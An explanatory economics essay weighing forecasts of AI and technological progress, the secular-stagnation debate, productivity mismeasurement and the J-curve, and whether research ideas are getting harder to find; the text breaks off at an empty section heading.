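In a 2015 interview with Cowen for Conversations with Tyler, Thiel said that AI felt "slightly overhyped" and was further away than most people believed. He said that everyone who predicted rapid change gave the same example, the driverless car, and he took this as a hint that there were few others. He estimated that driverless cars might replace at most 1 percent of the workforce and raise productivity by a few percent over a decade. A year later he told Kristol that they might add 5 percent to GDP, and called it "strangely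 unambitious" that nobody could describe a bigger change. But by Gordon's figures, 5 percent is more than half of what the internet-era productivity revival of 1996–2004 added to American output per hour. Two or three innovations of that size in a decade would have ended the stagnation Thiel complained of.

He also told Kristol that there was a "mini-AI bubble", and suggested that people in Silicon Valley had become so pessimistic about what humans could achieve that they were waiting for a machine to do it for them. He recalled that experts in 1970 had promised computers that understood language within a decade, and that others could have said the same in 1980. Translation still seemed "extremely far away" to him because Google's translator looked up how people had translated similar phrases, without using the meaning of the words. Google began replacing that system with a neural network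 later that year.

Thiel thought the usual belief that AI researchers only needed faster computers was probably naive. He argued that if a fairly simple theory of the mind existed, someone might already have built AI on the hardware of the 1970s or 1980s. Later language models do rest on a fairly simple method, but it worked well only when engineers trained very large networks on enormous amounts of text, which the computers of the 1980s could not have done.

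By late 2019 he was describing AI mainly as a surveillance tool. The Hoover Institution (2020) quotes him calling it "the big eye of Sauron", a reference to the all-seeing tyrant in *The Lord of the Rings*.

### How the forecasts turned out

Forecasters can misjudge what a machine will be able to do, or how much it will change jobs and output. Thiel badly underestimated machine translation, but the effect of good, free translation is hard to find in any country's productivity figures. Cowen judged the direction of language technology well but expected its economic effects too soon. Gordon's forecasts have mostly held, partly because they concerned slow-moving quantities over long periods. His reasoning has held up less well, because he often inferred a small effect from the clumsiness of machines that have since improved.

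| Who and when | Forecast | Type | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon, 2016 | Robots will take a long time to replace many workers in services, transport and construction | Economic effect | Right so far |
| Gordon, 2018 | 3-D printing will suit small batches, not mass production | Capability | Largely right |
| Gordon, 2018 | Long-distance truck drivers will be the first drivers replaced | Economic effect | Wrong so far: driverless taxis spread first |
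| Gordon, 2018 | Over 25 years AI will replace jobs gradually, not suddenly | Economic effect | Right so far, with about 17 years left |
| Cowen, 2013 | Computers are on the verge of understanding all of natural language | Capability | Right about the direction, but early by about ten years |
| Cowen, 2013 | Driverless cars already work | Capability | Premature: the first public taxi service without a driver opened in 2020 |
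| Cowen, 2013 | People may soon add nothing to a chess program | Capability | Right for ordinary games |
| Cowen, 2013 | The 10 to 15 percent who work well with machines will pull away from everyone else | Economic effect | Doubtful: American pay grew fastest near the bottom in the early 2020s |
| Thiel, 2014 | Strong AI is not worth worrying about this century | Capability | Open until 2100, but much less plausible now that AI writes software and proves new theorems |
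| Thiel, 2015 | Driverless cars will replace at most 1 percent of the workforce | Economic effect | Right so far, but people still drive most vehicles |
| Thiel, 2016 | Good machine translation is extremely far away | Capability | Wrong within a few years |

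## Weak demand as the rival explanation: secular stagnation

Gordon, Cowen and Thiel asked how fast technology was raising what the economy could produce. After the 2008 financial crisis, other economists argued that the United States was producing less than it already could because households and companies were spending too little. They called this lasting shortage of demand secular stagnation, using "secular" to mean long-term.

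### Hansen's shrinking outlets for saving

The Harvard economist Alvin Hansen first used the phrase "secular stagnation" in passing in 1934, according to a lecture on the history of the idea by Backhouse and Boianovsky (2015). He developed the argument in a December 1938 address to the American Economic Association, published as *Economic Progress and Declining Population Growth* (1939). People save part of their income. Unless someone else borrows and spends that money, companies can't sell everything they could make at full employment, so they cut output and jobs.

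Hansen thought three things had kept investment high in the nineteenth century: a growing population that needed houses, new territory, and inventions. He estimated that population growth alone accounted for about 60 percent of American capital formation in the second half of that century. But the American population was growing only half as fast in the 1930s as in the 1920s, and no important territory was left to settle. That left inventions, and he could see no new industry as large as the railways or the car. Steady investment in old industries was not enough, because a country saves more as it grows richer. If railway companies lay the same length of track every year, the extra savings have to go elsewhere.

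Hansen thought full employment would require faster technical progress than before, whereas many people in the 1930s blamed machines for unemployment. His forecast of stagnation failed because the Second World War, the baby boom and the building of the suburbs produced plenty of demand. Backhouse and Boianovsky found that economists used the term "secular stagnation" less and less after 1950.

### The interest rate a central bank can't reach

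Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, revived the idea in November 2013 at the *IMF Fourteenth Annual Research Conference in Honor of Stanley Fischer*. He was puzzled that reckless lending and a housing bubble had not made the economy overheat before 2008. He was also puzzled that, although the financial panic was over by late 2009, the share of adults in work had not risen in the four years since. He pointed out that one would expect factories to catch up on lost production after a long power cut. He suggested that the real interest rate needed for full employment had fallen to −2 or −3 percent in the mid-2000s.

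The real interest rate is the market rate minus expected inflation. When it falls, companies invest more and households usually save less. The equilibrium interest rate, also called the natural rate or r*, is the real rate at which planned saving equals planned investment at full employment. A central bank tries to steer the actual rate towards it, but can't set its policy rate much below zero, because people would hold cash instead.

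Suppose the equilibrium real rate is −2 percent and inflation is 1 percent. A policy rate of zero gives a real rate of −1 percent, which is one point too high. At full employment, output would be 100, but at this rate people want to save 21 and companies want to invest only 19. Companies are left with unsold goods and cut production, which reduces incomes and therefore saving. If people save 40 cents less for every dollar of income they lose, output has to fall to 95 before saving is down to 19. The economy settles there, and the central bank can't lower the rate further. If the slump cuts inflation to 0.5 percent, the real rate rises to −0.5 percent and the shortage of demand gets worse.

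In *Demand Side Secular Stagnation*, Summers (2015) gave several reasons why the equilibrium interest rate might have fallen. Population growth was slowing, rising inequality gave more income to people who save much of it, and developing countries were building up reserves. New companies also needed less capital. Starting a Silicon Valley firm cost $5–10 million in about 2000, but $1 million or less by 2015. He also mentioned the cash that Apple and Google could not find a use for. Thiel had taken Google's cash as a sign that the company had run out of ideas, but a company would also accumulate cash if its best ideas needed little money to carry out.

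### What each thesis predicts

| | Technological stagnation | Shortage of demand | United States, 2008–19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total factor productivity (TFP) | Grows slowly even at full employment | Need not slow, though a long slump may reduce it later | Grew slowly, after slowing before the crisis |
| Real interest rates | Low, because good investments are scarce | Very low, with the policy rate stuck near zero | Very low; policy rate near zero until the end of 2015 |
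| Inflation | No reason to fall | Persistently low | Mostly below the 2 percent target |
| Unemployment | Normal | High unless bubbles or government deficits support spending | 10 percent in 2009, about 3.5 percent by the end of 2019 |
| Investment | Weak, because slow growth requires less new capital | Weak compared with what people want to save | Weak for several years after the crisis |

Low interest rates and weak investment fit both theses, so Summers used inflation to decide between them. A poor harvest reduces wheat sales and raises the price, but when people lose their taste for bread, wheat sales and the price both fall. Output and inflation had both been low since the crisis, so he concluded that demand was an important part of the problem. This is reasonable evidence for the years right after 2008, but it is weaker for 2014. That year he noted that investors' forecast of American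 inflation over the next five years had fallen from 2.0 to 1.5 percent, but the price of oil halved over roughly the same period.

Gordon based his case on unemployment, which had fallen from 10 to 6 percent in five years even though output had grown by only 2.4 percent a year (*Secular Stagnation: A Supply-Side View*, 2015). If such modest growth was enough to use up idle workers, the economy's capacity must have been growing even more slowly. But Gordon conceded in *Distinguishing between secular stagnation and slow long-term growth* that many people had stopped looking for work, so the share of working-age people with jobs had hardly improved. Some of them returned to the labor force later in the decade, which suggests that Summers was right about part of the missing employment.

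The demand thesis explains slow productivity growth less well. TFP growth slowed around 2005, when unemployment was low, and did not recover when unemployment was low again. The 1970s slowdown came with high inflation, which by Summers's own test suggests a supply problem. Weak demand therefore explains much of the lost output and employment after 2008, but little of the long productivity record that Gordon's case is based on.

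### How the two theses became confused

The two theses were easy to confuse because both became prominent in the same slow recovery and both predicted more slow growth. Gordon's 2015 paper added to the confusion by using "secular stagnation" for slow growth in what the economy could produce, although he knew that he and Summers were discussing different things. Hansen's original argument also included a shortage of great inventions, but as a cause of weak investment.

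Weak demand and slow growth in productive capacity can also cause each other. If an economy needs $3 of capital for every dollar of annual output, growth of 3 percent a year requires net investment equal to 9 percent of output. At 1.5 percent growth it needs only 4.5 percent, so other spending has to rise to keep total demand from falling. Gordon described this effect and reported that net private investment fell from 3.8 percent of the capital stock in 2000–01 to 1.0 percent in 2013. Weak demand can in turn reduce supply, or as Summers put it, "Lack of demand creates lack of supply potential." Companies that can't sell what they already make buy less new equipment and may do less research, and people who are out of work for years lose skills.

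Storm goes further in *The Secular Stagnation of Productivity Growth* and attributes the productivity slowdown itself to weak demand. That could explain some of the weakness after 2008. But the slowdown began during the housing boom, when household borrowing was rising fast, and weak demand would have to have been holding back productivity even then.

### A global saving glut or the aftermath of debt

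Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the crisis, doubted that the equilibrium real rate could stay negative for long. In Brookings' *Why are interest rates so low, part 2*, he recalled the economist Paul Samuelson's argument that if real rates were permanently negative, it would be profitable to level the Rocky Mountains to save the fuel used in crossing them. He also noted that a central bank can reach a real rate of −2 percent when inflation is 2 percent, so Summers's thesis holds only if the equilibrium rate is even lower or inflation is below target.

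In *On Secular Stagnation*, Summers replied that inflation might stay below target for a decade, and that American real interest rates had been negative for at least 30 percent of the twentieth century. But many of those years had war or unexpected inflation, so they don't show that a peacetime economy needs a negative real rate to reach full employment.

Bernanke's alternative was a global saving glut. In Brookings' *Why are interest rates so low, part 3*, he argued that China, other Asian countries and oil exporters had saved far more than they invested at home. Much of the money went to the United States, where it lowered interest rates and raised the dollar. Americans bought more imports, and by 2006 the trade deficit was nearly 6 percent of GDP. This could explain why the housing bubble did not overheat the economy, since much of the extra spending went abroad. Summers thought the two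 accounts described the same phenomenon, and for the United States before 2008 they nearly do. They differ on causes and remedies. Bernanke mostly blamed policies, such as holding down exchange rates, which governments could reverse. Summers wanted more public investment.

Kenneth Rogoff, a Harvard economist who studies financial crises, thought the weakness was temporary. In a credit boom, rising house prices let people borrow more against their homes, which pushes prices up further. When prices fall, households and banks spend years repaying debt. In *Debt supercycle, not secular stagnation*, Rogoff argued that the slow American recovery resembled those after earlier banking crises. In a later paper, *Debt Supercycle versus Secular Stagnation* (2024), he added that the real yield on ten-year US government bonds fell by almost 3.5 percentage points between June 2007 and November 2012. Population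 and productivity trends change too slowly to explain such a sudden fall. They could still explain the gradual decline in real rates that Summers had traced over the previous 30 years, so each account may explain part of the fall.

### Inflation and interest rates after 2021

American inflation reached about 9 percent in mid-2022, and the Federal Reserve raised its policy rate from near zero to more than 5 percent by the summer of 2023. Disrupted supplies and the war in Ukraine caused some of the inflation, so it is not clear evidence of excess demand. Interest rates are better evidence. By 2024 the policy rate was more than two percentage points above inflation. If the equilibrium real rate had still been −2 percent, rates that high should have caused a severe recession, yet unemployment was only about 4 percent at the end of the year.

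The thesis therefore failed as a forecast of permanently weak demand, at least for the United States, but it may still be right about the 2010s. Summers had always said that government borrowing could raise the equilibrium rate, and governments borrowed enormous sums during the pandemic. Rogoff reports that Summers and the economist Lukasz Rachel estimated in 2019 that real rates would have been about three percentage points lower without the growth of government deficits and old-age support since the early 1970s. On this view, private demand could still be weak. But this is hard to test unless governments cut their borrowing sharply, because deficits can hide the weakness for decades.

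Rogoff attributes the higher rates to record public and private debt, spending on defence and green energy, pressure for redistribution, care for the very old, and investors' fear of inflation. None of these requires faster technical progress, so the rise in rates is not by itself evidence that technological stagnation has ended.

### AI investment and the equilibrium rate

Artificial intelligence could raise the equilibrium rate because building data centres uses up savings now, and people who expect AI to make them richer may save less. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) reports that the five largest investors spent $200 billion in 2024 and may spend nearly $1 trillion by 2027, almost a fifth of current American private investment. Hansen was looking for an investment outlet on this scale in 1938.

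AI spending has so far had little effect on total investment. Private investment has been roughly flat as a share of GDP since 2018, because lower spending on housing has offset the spending on AI. High interest rates have discouraged house building, and data centres have raised the cost of construction materials. Cristina Arellano, an economist at the bank, adds that the technology sector accounts for about 15 percent of American output but only 7 percent of consumption. In standard models the equilibrium rate depends mainly on how fast consumption grows, so growth concentrated in that sector may raise it only a little. She still expects AI to push the rate up in the short and medium run. Brookings' *Can fiscal, AI, or monetary news explain the rise in r\*?* (2026) treats AI, government finances and monetary policy as possible causes of the rise.

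Schmedders (2026) notes in *Why the Fed is not ready to bet on AI just yet* that Kevin Warsh, before becoming chair of the Federal Reserve, argued that AI could strongly reduce inflation. That could happen even if the equilibrium interest rate rose. If that rate rises from 1 to 1.5 percent while inflation falls from 3 to 2 percent, the matching policy rate falls from 4 to 3.5 percent. As of August 2026, the Minneapolis Fed saw no clear sign that AI was lowering inflation.

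### Rapid invention in a slump

The 1930s show that demand can be weak while technology advances quickly. *Secular Stagnation and Monetary Policy* (2016) cites a forecast that output per working-age American would grow by the same amount from 2007 to 2019 as it had from 1929 to 1941. By that measure, both periods were lost decades. Hansen, who lived through the earlier slump, thought great inventions had dried up. But Gordon found that productivity grew as fast in the late 1930s as at any time in American history, whereas total factor productivity grew very slowly after 2007.

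Rapid invention can even cause a shortage of demand by making equipment cheaper. If the price of a computer falls from $1,000 to $800, a company has to buy 25 percent more computers to spend as much as before. According to Bruegel's *Blogs review*, Summers said that information technology was getting about 20 percent cheaper each year relative to other goods, so the same savings bought far more equipment. Eichengreen (2015), in *Secular Stagnation: The Long View*, compared four explanations of secular stagnation and found the most support in economic history for the falling price of investment goods. If he is right, the shortage of demand came partly from technical progress.

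A believer in accelerating change could therefore accept everything Summers said about the 2010s. His account would weaken Kurzweil's forecast of ever faster economic growth, but not Kurzweil's claim that technology itself was speeding up. Gordon's thesis directly contradicts that claim. Rogoff rejects secular stagnation and expects a great deal from AI, but doubts that the acceleration predicted by singularity theorists is close.

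Solving the two problems would also have different effects. If weak demand holds output 5 percent below capacity, ending the shortage would raise output once, by about 5 percent. Raising TFP growth from 0.6 to 2.0 percent a year would add as much in less than four years, and about 32 percent in twenty.

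## Did the statistics miss progress, or record it late?

Summers and Gordon disagreed about why growth was slow, but both accepted the official figures as roughly right, which many technologists did not. Some technologists thought statisticians were missing much of what the internet gave people. Others thought new technology had real benefits that had not yet reached output. Economists have thoroughly tested the claim about missed output for the years after 2004, but the claim about delay is harder to test.

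### How progress can escape the statistics

To measure real output, statisticians take what buyers spent and remove the effect of price changes. If spending on phones rises by 5 percent and phone prices rise by 2 percent, they record about 3 percent more output. If the phones also get 4 percent better and the price index misses it, true growth is about 7 percent. Brynjolfsson pointed out that this method misses free services almost completely.

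Official statistics have long recorded some progress late. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016) point out in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* that video recorders and mobile phones entered the American consumer price index about a decade after they went on sale, when their prices had already fallen by some 80 percent. But an error that stays the same size can't create a slowdown. If statisticians miss half a percentage point of growth every year, a recorded fall in growth from 3 to 1.5 percent is really a fall from 3.5 to 2. In a poll of economists by the Kent Clark Center, Daron Acemoglu of MIT answered that productivity had always been mismeasured and that there was no compelling evidence that this had got worse.

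In *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, the economist Chad Syverson (2016) estimated how much higher U.S. output would have been without the slowdown. Labour productivity grew by 0.711 percent a quarter from 1995 to 2004 and by 0.330 percent a quarter after that. Compounded over the 43 quarters to the autumn of 2015, the difference of 0.381 points makes output about 18 percent lower than it would have been at the earlier rate (1.00381^43 = 1.178). That series leaves out government and farming, so he used a more cautious estimate for the whole economy of $2.7 trillion a year, or $8,400 per person. The version published in 2017 put the figure at $3 trillion or more. For mismeasurement to explain the whole slowdown, Americans must have enjoyed that much more unrecorded benefit in 2015 than in 2004.

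### What free services are worth

Free online services have no price, but researchers can estimate their value from what people pay for the internet access they require, or from how long people spend online. Syverson collected such estimates and updated them to 2015.

| Basis of the estimate | Unrecorded value, $ billion | Share of the missing $2.7 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from households that switched from dial-up to broadband | 17–26 | 1 percent or less |
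| Two other studies of broadband's value to households | 54–96 | 2–4 percent |
| Households' choices among broadband plans | up to 132 | 5 percent |
| Time spent online, valued at the after-tax wage | 842 | 31 percent |

The largest estimate depends on the value of leisure. The average person had 10.8 hours of free time a day, worth $86,300 a year at an after-tax wage of $21.90 an hour. Adding disposable income of $42,100 gives a total of $128,400. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Peter Klenow had estimated, from 2005 data, that internet access was worth up to 3 percent of this total, or about $3,850 per person. Syverson applied that value to the 80 percent of Americans with broadband in 2015 and subtracted the equivalent for 2004, when about 12 percent had it.

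Syverson says that valuing every free hour at the full wage is generous. But he also kept the 3 percent share fixed, so the entire increase comes from more people getting broadband and none from the internet becoming more useful to each of them. Smartphones and most social networks spread after 2005, so his estimate probably misses some of the gain. But the share would have had to rise to almost 9 percent to account for all $2.7 trillion. That is about $11,000 a year for each user, or more than a quarter of the average person's disposable income.

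Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Gannamaneni used a more direct method in *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being*. They offered people money to give up Facebook for a time and concluded that digital goods had brought large gains that GDP misses. These experiments measure a service's total value. Uncounted gains can explain the slowdown only if they are larger than those earlier statistics missed, and people would also have demanded a lot to give up television or antibiotics. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept this point and judge that free services make up a meaningful part of the missing output, but not all of it.

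Byrne and colleagues raised a more basic objection. They argued that an evening on Facebook is valuable but isn't something the market produced, much like a family's game of football. GDP counts the ball the family buys, but it has never counted the time they spend playing. They estimated that the growing value of free services was equivalent to about 0.3 percentage points of growth a year, compared with a slowdown of about 1.75 points. Even if GDP included all of this value, it would explain about a sixth of the slowdown.

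They also considered treating advertising as payment, in which viewers exchange their attention for content. Advertising is only about 1.3 percent of business output and grows at much the same rate as the rest, so counting it this way adds less than 0.01 points a year.

### Better computers, made elsewhere

Official price data for computers did become less accurate after 2004. They show the price of computers and related equipment falling by 19.3 percent a year in 1995–2004 and by 6.6 percent a year in 2004–14. Using outside research on prices and performance, Byrne and colleagues put the declines at 27.3 and 18.6 percent a year. The official data therefore understated the annual decline by 8 percentage points in the first period and 12 in the second.

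The measurement error for computers and communications equipment grew, but its effect on American output growth shrank because production moved abroad. The equipment's share of business output fell from 2.9 percent in the late 1990s to 0.5 percent in 2014. As a rough guide, an error of 8 percentage points on 2.9 percent of output hides 0.23 points of growth, while an error of 12 points on 0.5 percent hides 0.06.

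Byrne and colleagues then corrected for software, specialised equipment, and intangible investment such as training. Finally, they made smaller corrections for trade, fracking, online shopping, and faster internet connections. The table shows annual labour productivity growth in percent.

| | 1995–2004 | 2004–14 | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published figures | 3.26 | 1.44 | 1.82 |
| With corrections for equipment, software and intangibles | 3.75 | 1.62 | 2.13 |
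| With the smaller corrections as well | about 3.65 | about 1.7 | about 1.9 |

The corrections raise growth in both periods, but more during the boom. The slowdown in total factor productivity (TFP) changes little, because better computers count as capital as well as output.

Official price data are poor for software and specialised equipment, which make up about two thirds of investment in information technology. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $1 million in 2008 to $1,000 in 2015, yet official prices for most specialised electronics have risen since the late 1990s. To test the possible effect, Byrne and colleagues assumed that software prices had fallen 5 percentage points a year faster than recorded, but only after 2004. This added just 0.1 percentage points to growth. Productivity also slowed in shops, factories and utilities, where output is easier to measure.

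Syverson looked for the same effect across countries. If unrecorded digital benefits caused the slowdown, countries that used more digital technology should have slowed more. Labour productivity growth fell in 29 of 30 countries between 1995–2004 and 2005–14, from an average of 2.58 percent a year to 1.38 percent. In the 25 countries with the necessary data, a country with 10 percentage points more households on broadband slowed by only 0.01 percentage points more. This estimate is imprecise because it covers so few countries. A country with 30 points more households on broadband could plausibly have had a slowdown half a point larger or smaller. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence against unrecorded digital benefits being the main cause than against their making a modest contribution.

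He also asked how fast the digital industries would have had to grow. Computer makers, software and media companies, telephone networks and computer services together produced about $0.85 trillion in 2004 and $1.40 trillion in 2015, at 2015 prices. If they had also produced the missing $2.7 trillion, their output would have grown almost fivefold in 11 years.

Syverson's last test used the fact that GDP should equal the total income people earn from producing it. Recorded income has exceeded recorded GDP since 2004, as one would expect if companies were paying staff to make products they gave away. But the gap opened in 1998, during the boom, and it came from high profits rather than wages.

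### New products from new competitors

Product replacement, like digital goods, may cause errors in the statistics. When a product disappears from the shops, statisticians often assume that the price of its replacement moved like the prices of surviving products. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2019), in *Missing Growth from Creative Destruction*, argued that this assumption misses progress, because a rival's product usually drives out an old one by being better value.

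Their 2018 working paper gives an example. Suppose 80 of 100 products stay the same and their prices rise by 4 percent. Existing makers improve ten others, and rivals replace the last ten with better products. After allowing for quality, the prices of these 20 fall by 6 percent. True inflation is 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 6 = 2 percent. Statisticians who leave out the ten replaced products calculate 2.9 percent. If total spending rises by 4 percent, they record real growth of 1.1 percent instead of 2 percent.

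To estimate how much growth this hides, Aghion and colleagues used market shares. If new products are better value, established businesses should lose customers to them:

missing growth = ln(S₀ / S₁) / (σ − 1)

Here S₀ and S₁ are the market shares, last year and this year, of businesses that operated in both years, and σ measures how readily customers switch. If the share falls from 98 to 97 percent and σ is 3, missing growth is about 0.5 percentage points. If σ is 5, it is about 0.26 points, because a smaller advantage then attracts the same number of customers. The estimates use employment at individual workplaces in place of market share. They cover three periods and are given in percent a year.

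| | 1983–95 | 1996–2005 | 2006–13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded productivity growth | 1.80 | 2.68 | 0.98 |
| Missing growth | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Total | 2.32 | 3.16 | 1.63 |

The recorded rates are higher than other TFP figures because Aghion and colleagues expressed TFP as a gain in labour efficiency and included the contribution of research. Missing growth rose by 0.17 percentage points when recorded growth fell by 1.70, so the increase explains a tenth of the slowdown.

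The missing half point a year still matters for living standards because it compounds to about 16 percent over 30 years. That counts against Thiel's suggestion that living standards had hardly risen, but not against his claim that progress had slowed.

More than 60 percent of the missing growth came from hotels, restaurants and shops, perhaps because national chains were opening new branches. The method assumes that new products come from new workplaces, so it would miss an app that programmers wrote in an existing office. It also gives little weight to an online service with few employees. The studies by Syverson and by Byrne and colleagues are better evidence on digital goods.

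### Electric motors in factories

The economic historian Paul David made the best-known case for delay in a 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. In an August 2026 essay for the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington policy organisation, Syverson cites it to show how much a new technology depends on investment in training and organisation.

In his TED talk, Brynjolfsson used David's example of factory electrification, in which factories gained little until a new generation of managers redesigned them. In a steam-powered factory, one engine drove all the machines through overhead shafts and belts. Machines had to stand where the shafts could reach them, often on several floors, and the shafts kept turning even when only a few machines were in use. Replacing the engine with a single large motor left the shafts in place. Once each machine had its own motor, owners could arrange machines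 in the order of the work, put them in single-storey buildings, and stop one without stopping the rest. But this often required a new factory, and few owners wanted to scrap one that still worked. Edison opened his first commercial power stations in 1882, yet electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of American factories' mechanical power in 1900 and did not reach half until about 1920. Manufacturing productivity grew very fast in the 1920s.

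David was responding to the economist Robert Solow's remark that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Productivity growth revived in the mid-1990s, which supported David's argument. But explaining slow growth after 2004 in the same way required a second delay. Syverson has pointed out that electricity and the engine raised productivity in several waves, so computing might do so too. But electricity is a famous example partly because it succeeded. Nuclear power and supersonic flight had also been in development for decades when Thiel complained about them, and neither had transformed the economy.

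### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Syverson turned the idea of delay into a theory about measurement. They start from a gap in the accounts. If a company's staff build an office, statisticians count the building as output. If the same staff spend the year redesigning how the company works, statisticians count their hours but usually not the result, although it too will help the company produce more in future. The error changes direction over time:

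1. A company adopts a general-purpose technology and moves staff from production to training and reorganisation. Recorded output falls while recorded hours stay the same, so productivity looks too low.
2. When the reorganisation is complete, the company produces more. Statisticians record the extra goods but not the reorganisation that helps to make them, so TFP growth looks too high.

On a graph, the dip and later rise look like a letter J. Suppose a company has 100 workers, each producing goods worth $100,000 a year. For two years it assigns ten of them to reorganisation, and this work is worth as much as the goods they would otherwise have produced, $1 million a year.

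| Year | Goods, $ million | Unrecorded reorganisation, $ million | Recorded output per worker, $ | True output per worker, $ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 90,000 | 100,000 |
| 3 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 90,000 | 100,000 |
| 4 | 10.6 | 0 | 106,000 | 106,000 |

Recorded labour productivity falls by 10 percent in year 2 and jumps by 18 percent in year 4, while true productivity stays level and then rises by 6 percent. Statisticians would credit all of that 6 percent to TFP, since they see the same workers and machines as in year 1. But the company has $2 million of additional capital. If this has to earn 20 percent a year to cover its cost and gradual loss of value, it accounts for $400,000 of the extra $600,000, and TFP has risen by only about 2 percent.

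For a whole economy, the correction depends on how fast hidden investment is growing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe it as a weighted average:

true growth = (1 − s) × g + s × (i − k)

In this example, recorded productivity grows 1 percent a year (g), recorded capital grows 4 percent (k) and hidden investment makes up 5 percent of true output (s). If hidden investment grows 10 percent a year (i), true productivity growth is 1.25 percent. If hidden investment grows only 3 percent, true productivity growth is 0.9 percent, so the official figure is slightly too high.

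Economists estimate hidden capital from stock market values, since some companies are worth far more than their recorded assets. For some information technology, total capital may be as much as $12 for each dollar of visible investment. Share prices also reflect market power and optimism, so this method could overstate hidden capital.

The J-curve does not explain the slowdown after 2004. Including hidden investment in software, hardware and research raises TFP growth from 1.63 to 2.20 percent a year for 1995–2004, and from 0.40 to 0.71 percent after 2005. This increases the slowdown from 1.23 to 1.49 percentage points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge this, but still consider delay the most convincing explanation because they expect the benefits of AI and other recent technologies to come later.

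### What could prove the delay argument wrong

A long enough lag could explain any period of slow growth, a problem shared by Mokyr's argument about scientific instruments. Brynjolfsson and colleagues concede that claims about technologies in their early stages are "difficult to falsify" until decades have passed. In his 2026 essay, Syverson wrote that measured productivity can be too low for well over a decade, so slow recorded growth alongside wide use of AI would not show that AI had no effect. That is correct, but it also means that slow growth is not evidence of a coming boom.

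The theory makes other predictions that could be proved wrong sooner. Companies have to spend on reorganisation before they benefit, so hidden investment should rise during the slow years. Byrne and colleagues used a broad measure of intangibles that includes training, design and organisation. Including these added about 0.1 percentage points to labour productivity growth in 1995–2004 and nothing in 2004–14. The theory implies a larger effect in the later period, not a smaller one, though the data on such spending are rough. Early adopters of a technology should also recover first. If they were still no more productive than similar late adopters after 15 years, delay would be a poor explanation for that technology's missing productivity gains.

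If the statistics first understate productivity growth and later overstate it, the errors should roughly cancel over a long enough period. Gordon's average growth rate for 1970–2014 covers both the computer's slow start and its boom, yet it is still far below his average for 1920–70. A supporter of the theory can also name a growth rate and a date in advance, as Brynjolfsson did in his bet with Gordon.

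### How much of the slowdown remains

Free services could account for 0.3 percentage points of the slowdown after 2004, and missing growth from new competitors for 0.17. Together they make up about a quarter of the 1.82-point fall in labour productivity growth. This is a high estimate because it leaves out the corrections for computers and software, which enlarge the slowdown. Replacing the 0.3 points with the $842 billion estimate for time online would still leave about 60 percent of the slowdown unexplained.

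Economists are less certain about the slowdown of the 1970s. Byrne and colleagues cite Zvi Griliches's 1994 finding that it occurred mainly in industries whose output is hard to measure, whereas Gordon attributes it to the end of an unusually strong half-century. The estimates by Aghion and colleagues begin in 1983, too late to settle the question.

If the argument about delay is right, the slow growth was real but temporary, as Cowen expected, and Gordon's forecast for the years to 2040 is too low.

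## Are ideas getting harder to find?

Most of the American productivity slowdown remains even with better measurement. It happened while the country was employing many more researchers, which led Thiel to conclude that each scientist was achieving far less than one in 1920. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb examined the problem in a 2017 working paper and a 2020 article, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They concluded that ideas were getting harder to find in every industry, product and group of firms they studied. Their critics mostly accept that growth now takes more research, but doubt that a shortage of ideas is the reason.

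### Research effort and growth

Bloom and colleagues start from an identity:

growth rate of a technology = research productivity × effective number of researchers

The growth rate equals research productivity times the number of researchers. If 1,000 researchers raise wheat yields by 2 percent a year, and it later takes 4,000 to achieve the same growth, research productivity has fallen to a quarter of its former level. The equation is true by definition, so it can show that research productivity fell but can't explain why.

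To estimate the effective number of researchers, Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by the average wage of highly educated workers. A laboratory that spent $10 million when such workers earned $50,000 counts as 200 researchers. If it later spends $40 million when they earn $100,000, it counts as 400. The method counts spending on equipment as if it had paid for staff, and it does not adjust for improvements in researchers' ability. If wages rose partly because scientists became more capable, research effort grew faster than estimated and research productivity fell further.

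The paper grew out of a puzzle in growth theory. In the economist Paul Romer's 1990 model, existing knowledge makes researchers more productive, so a constant number of researchers produces a constant growth rate and a larger number produces a higher one. Charles Jones pointed out in 1995 that the number of American scientists and engineers in research had risen from under 200,000 in 1950 to nearly a million in 1987, with no comparable rise in the growth rate.

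Romer's defenders replied that an economy may need more researchers to sustain the same growth because it makes more products. Suppose an economy makes ten products, and ten researchers improve each of them by 2 percent a year. Later it makes 20 products, again with ten researchers and 2 percent growth for each. The number of researchers has doubled and overall growth has not changed, yet each product is no harder to improve than before. Jones (2023), in a set of lecture slides titled *How I Work and Other Random Points*, explains that he and his co-authors wrote the paper to answer this argument, which required measuring research productivity within single technologies.

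### Chips, crops, medicines and companies

| Technology | Progress | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | Transistors per chip doubled about every two years | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Major American crops, 1969–2009 | Yields rose about 1.5 percent a year | 6- to 24-fold, depending on the crop | Similar to the rise in effort |
| New drugs, 1970–2015 | Annual approvals rose by about 80 percent | 9-fold | 5-fold |
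| US economy, 1930s–2000s | Total factor productivity (TFP) growth fell by almost half | 23-fold | 41-fold |

Chips are the strongest example of ideas getting harder to find, because transistor density is a physical quantity and its growth was steady for decades. The industry had to double its research effort about every ten years to keep up that pace. Kurzweil's model of accelerating change did not account for this growing effort.

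The medical results are less regular. Research productivity against cancer rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s, then fell. In the mid-1980s, each published clinical trial on cancer was associated with a gain of more than eight years of life per 100,000 people. By 2006, the figure was just over one year.

Bloom and colleagues also studied publicly traded companies. Research productivity fell in more than 85 percent of them, by about 10 percent a year on average. This is the weakest part of the evidence because Bloom and colleagues measured ideas by the growth of a company's sales, staff or market value, and a company can grow by taking customers from a rival without inventing anything.

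### Why a discovery might cost more

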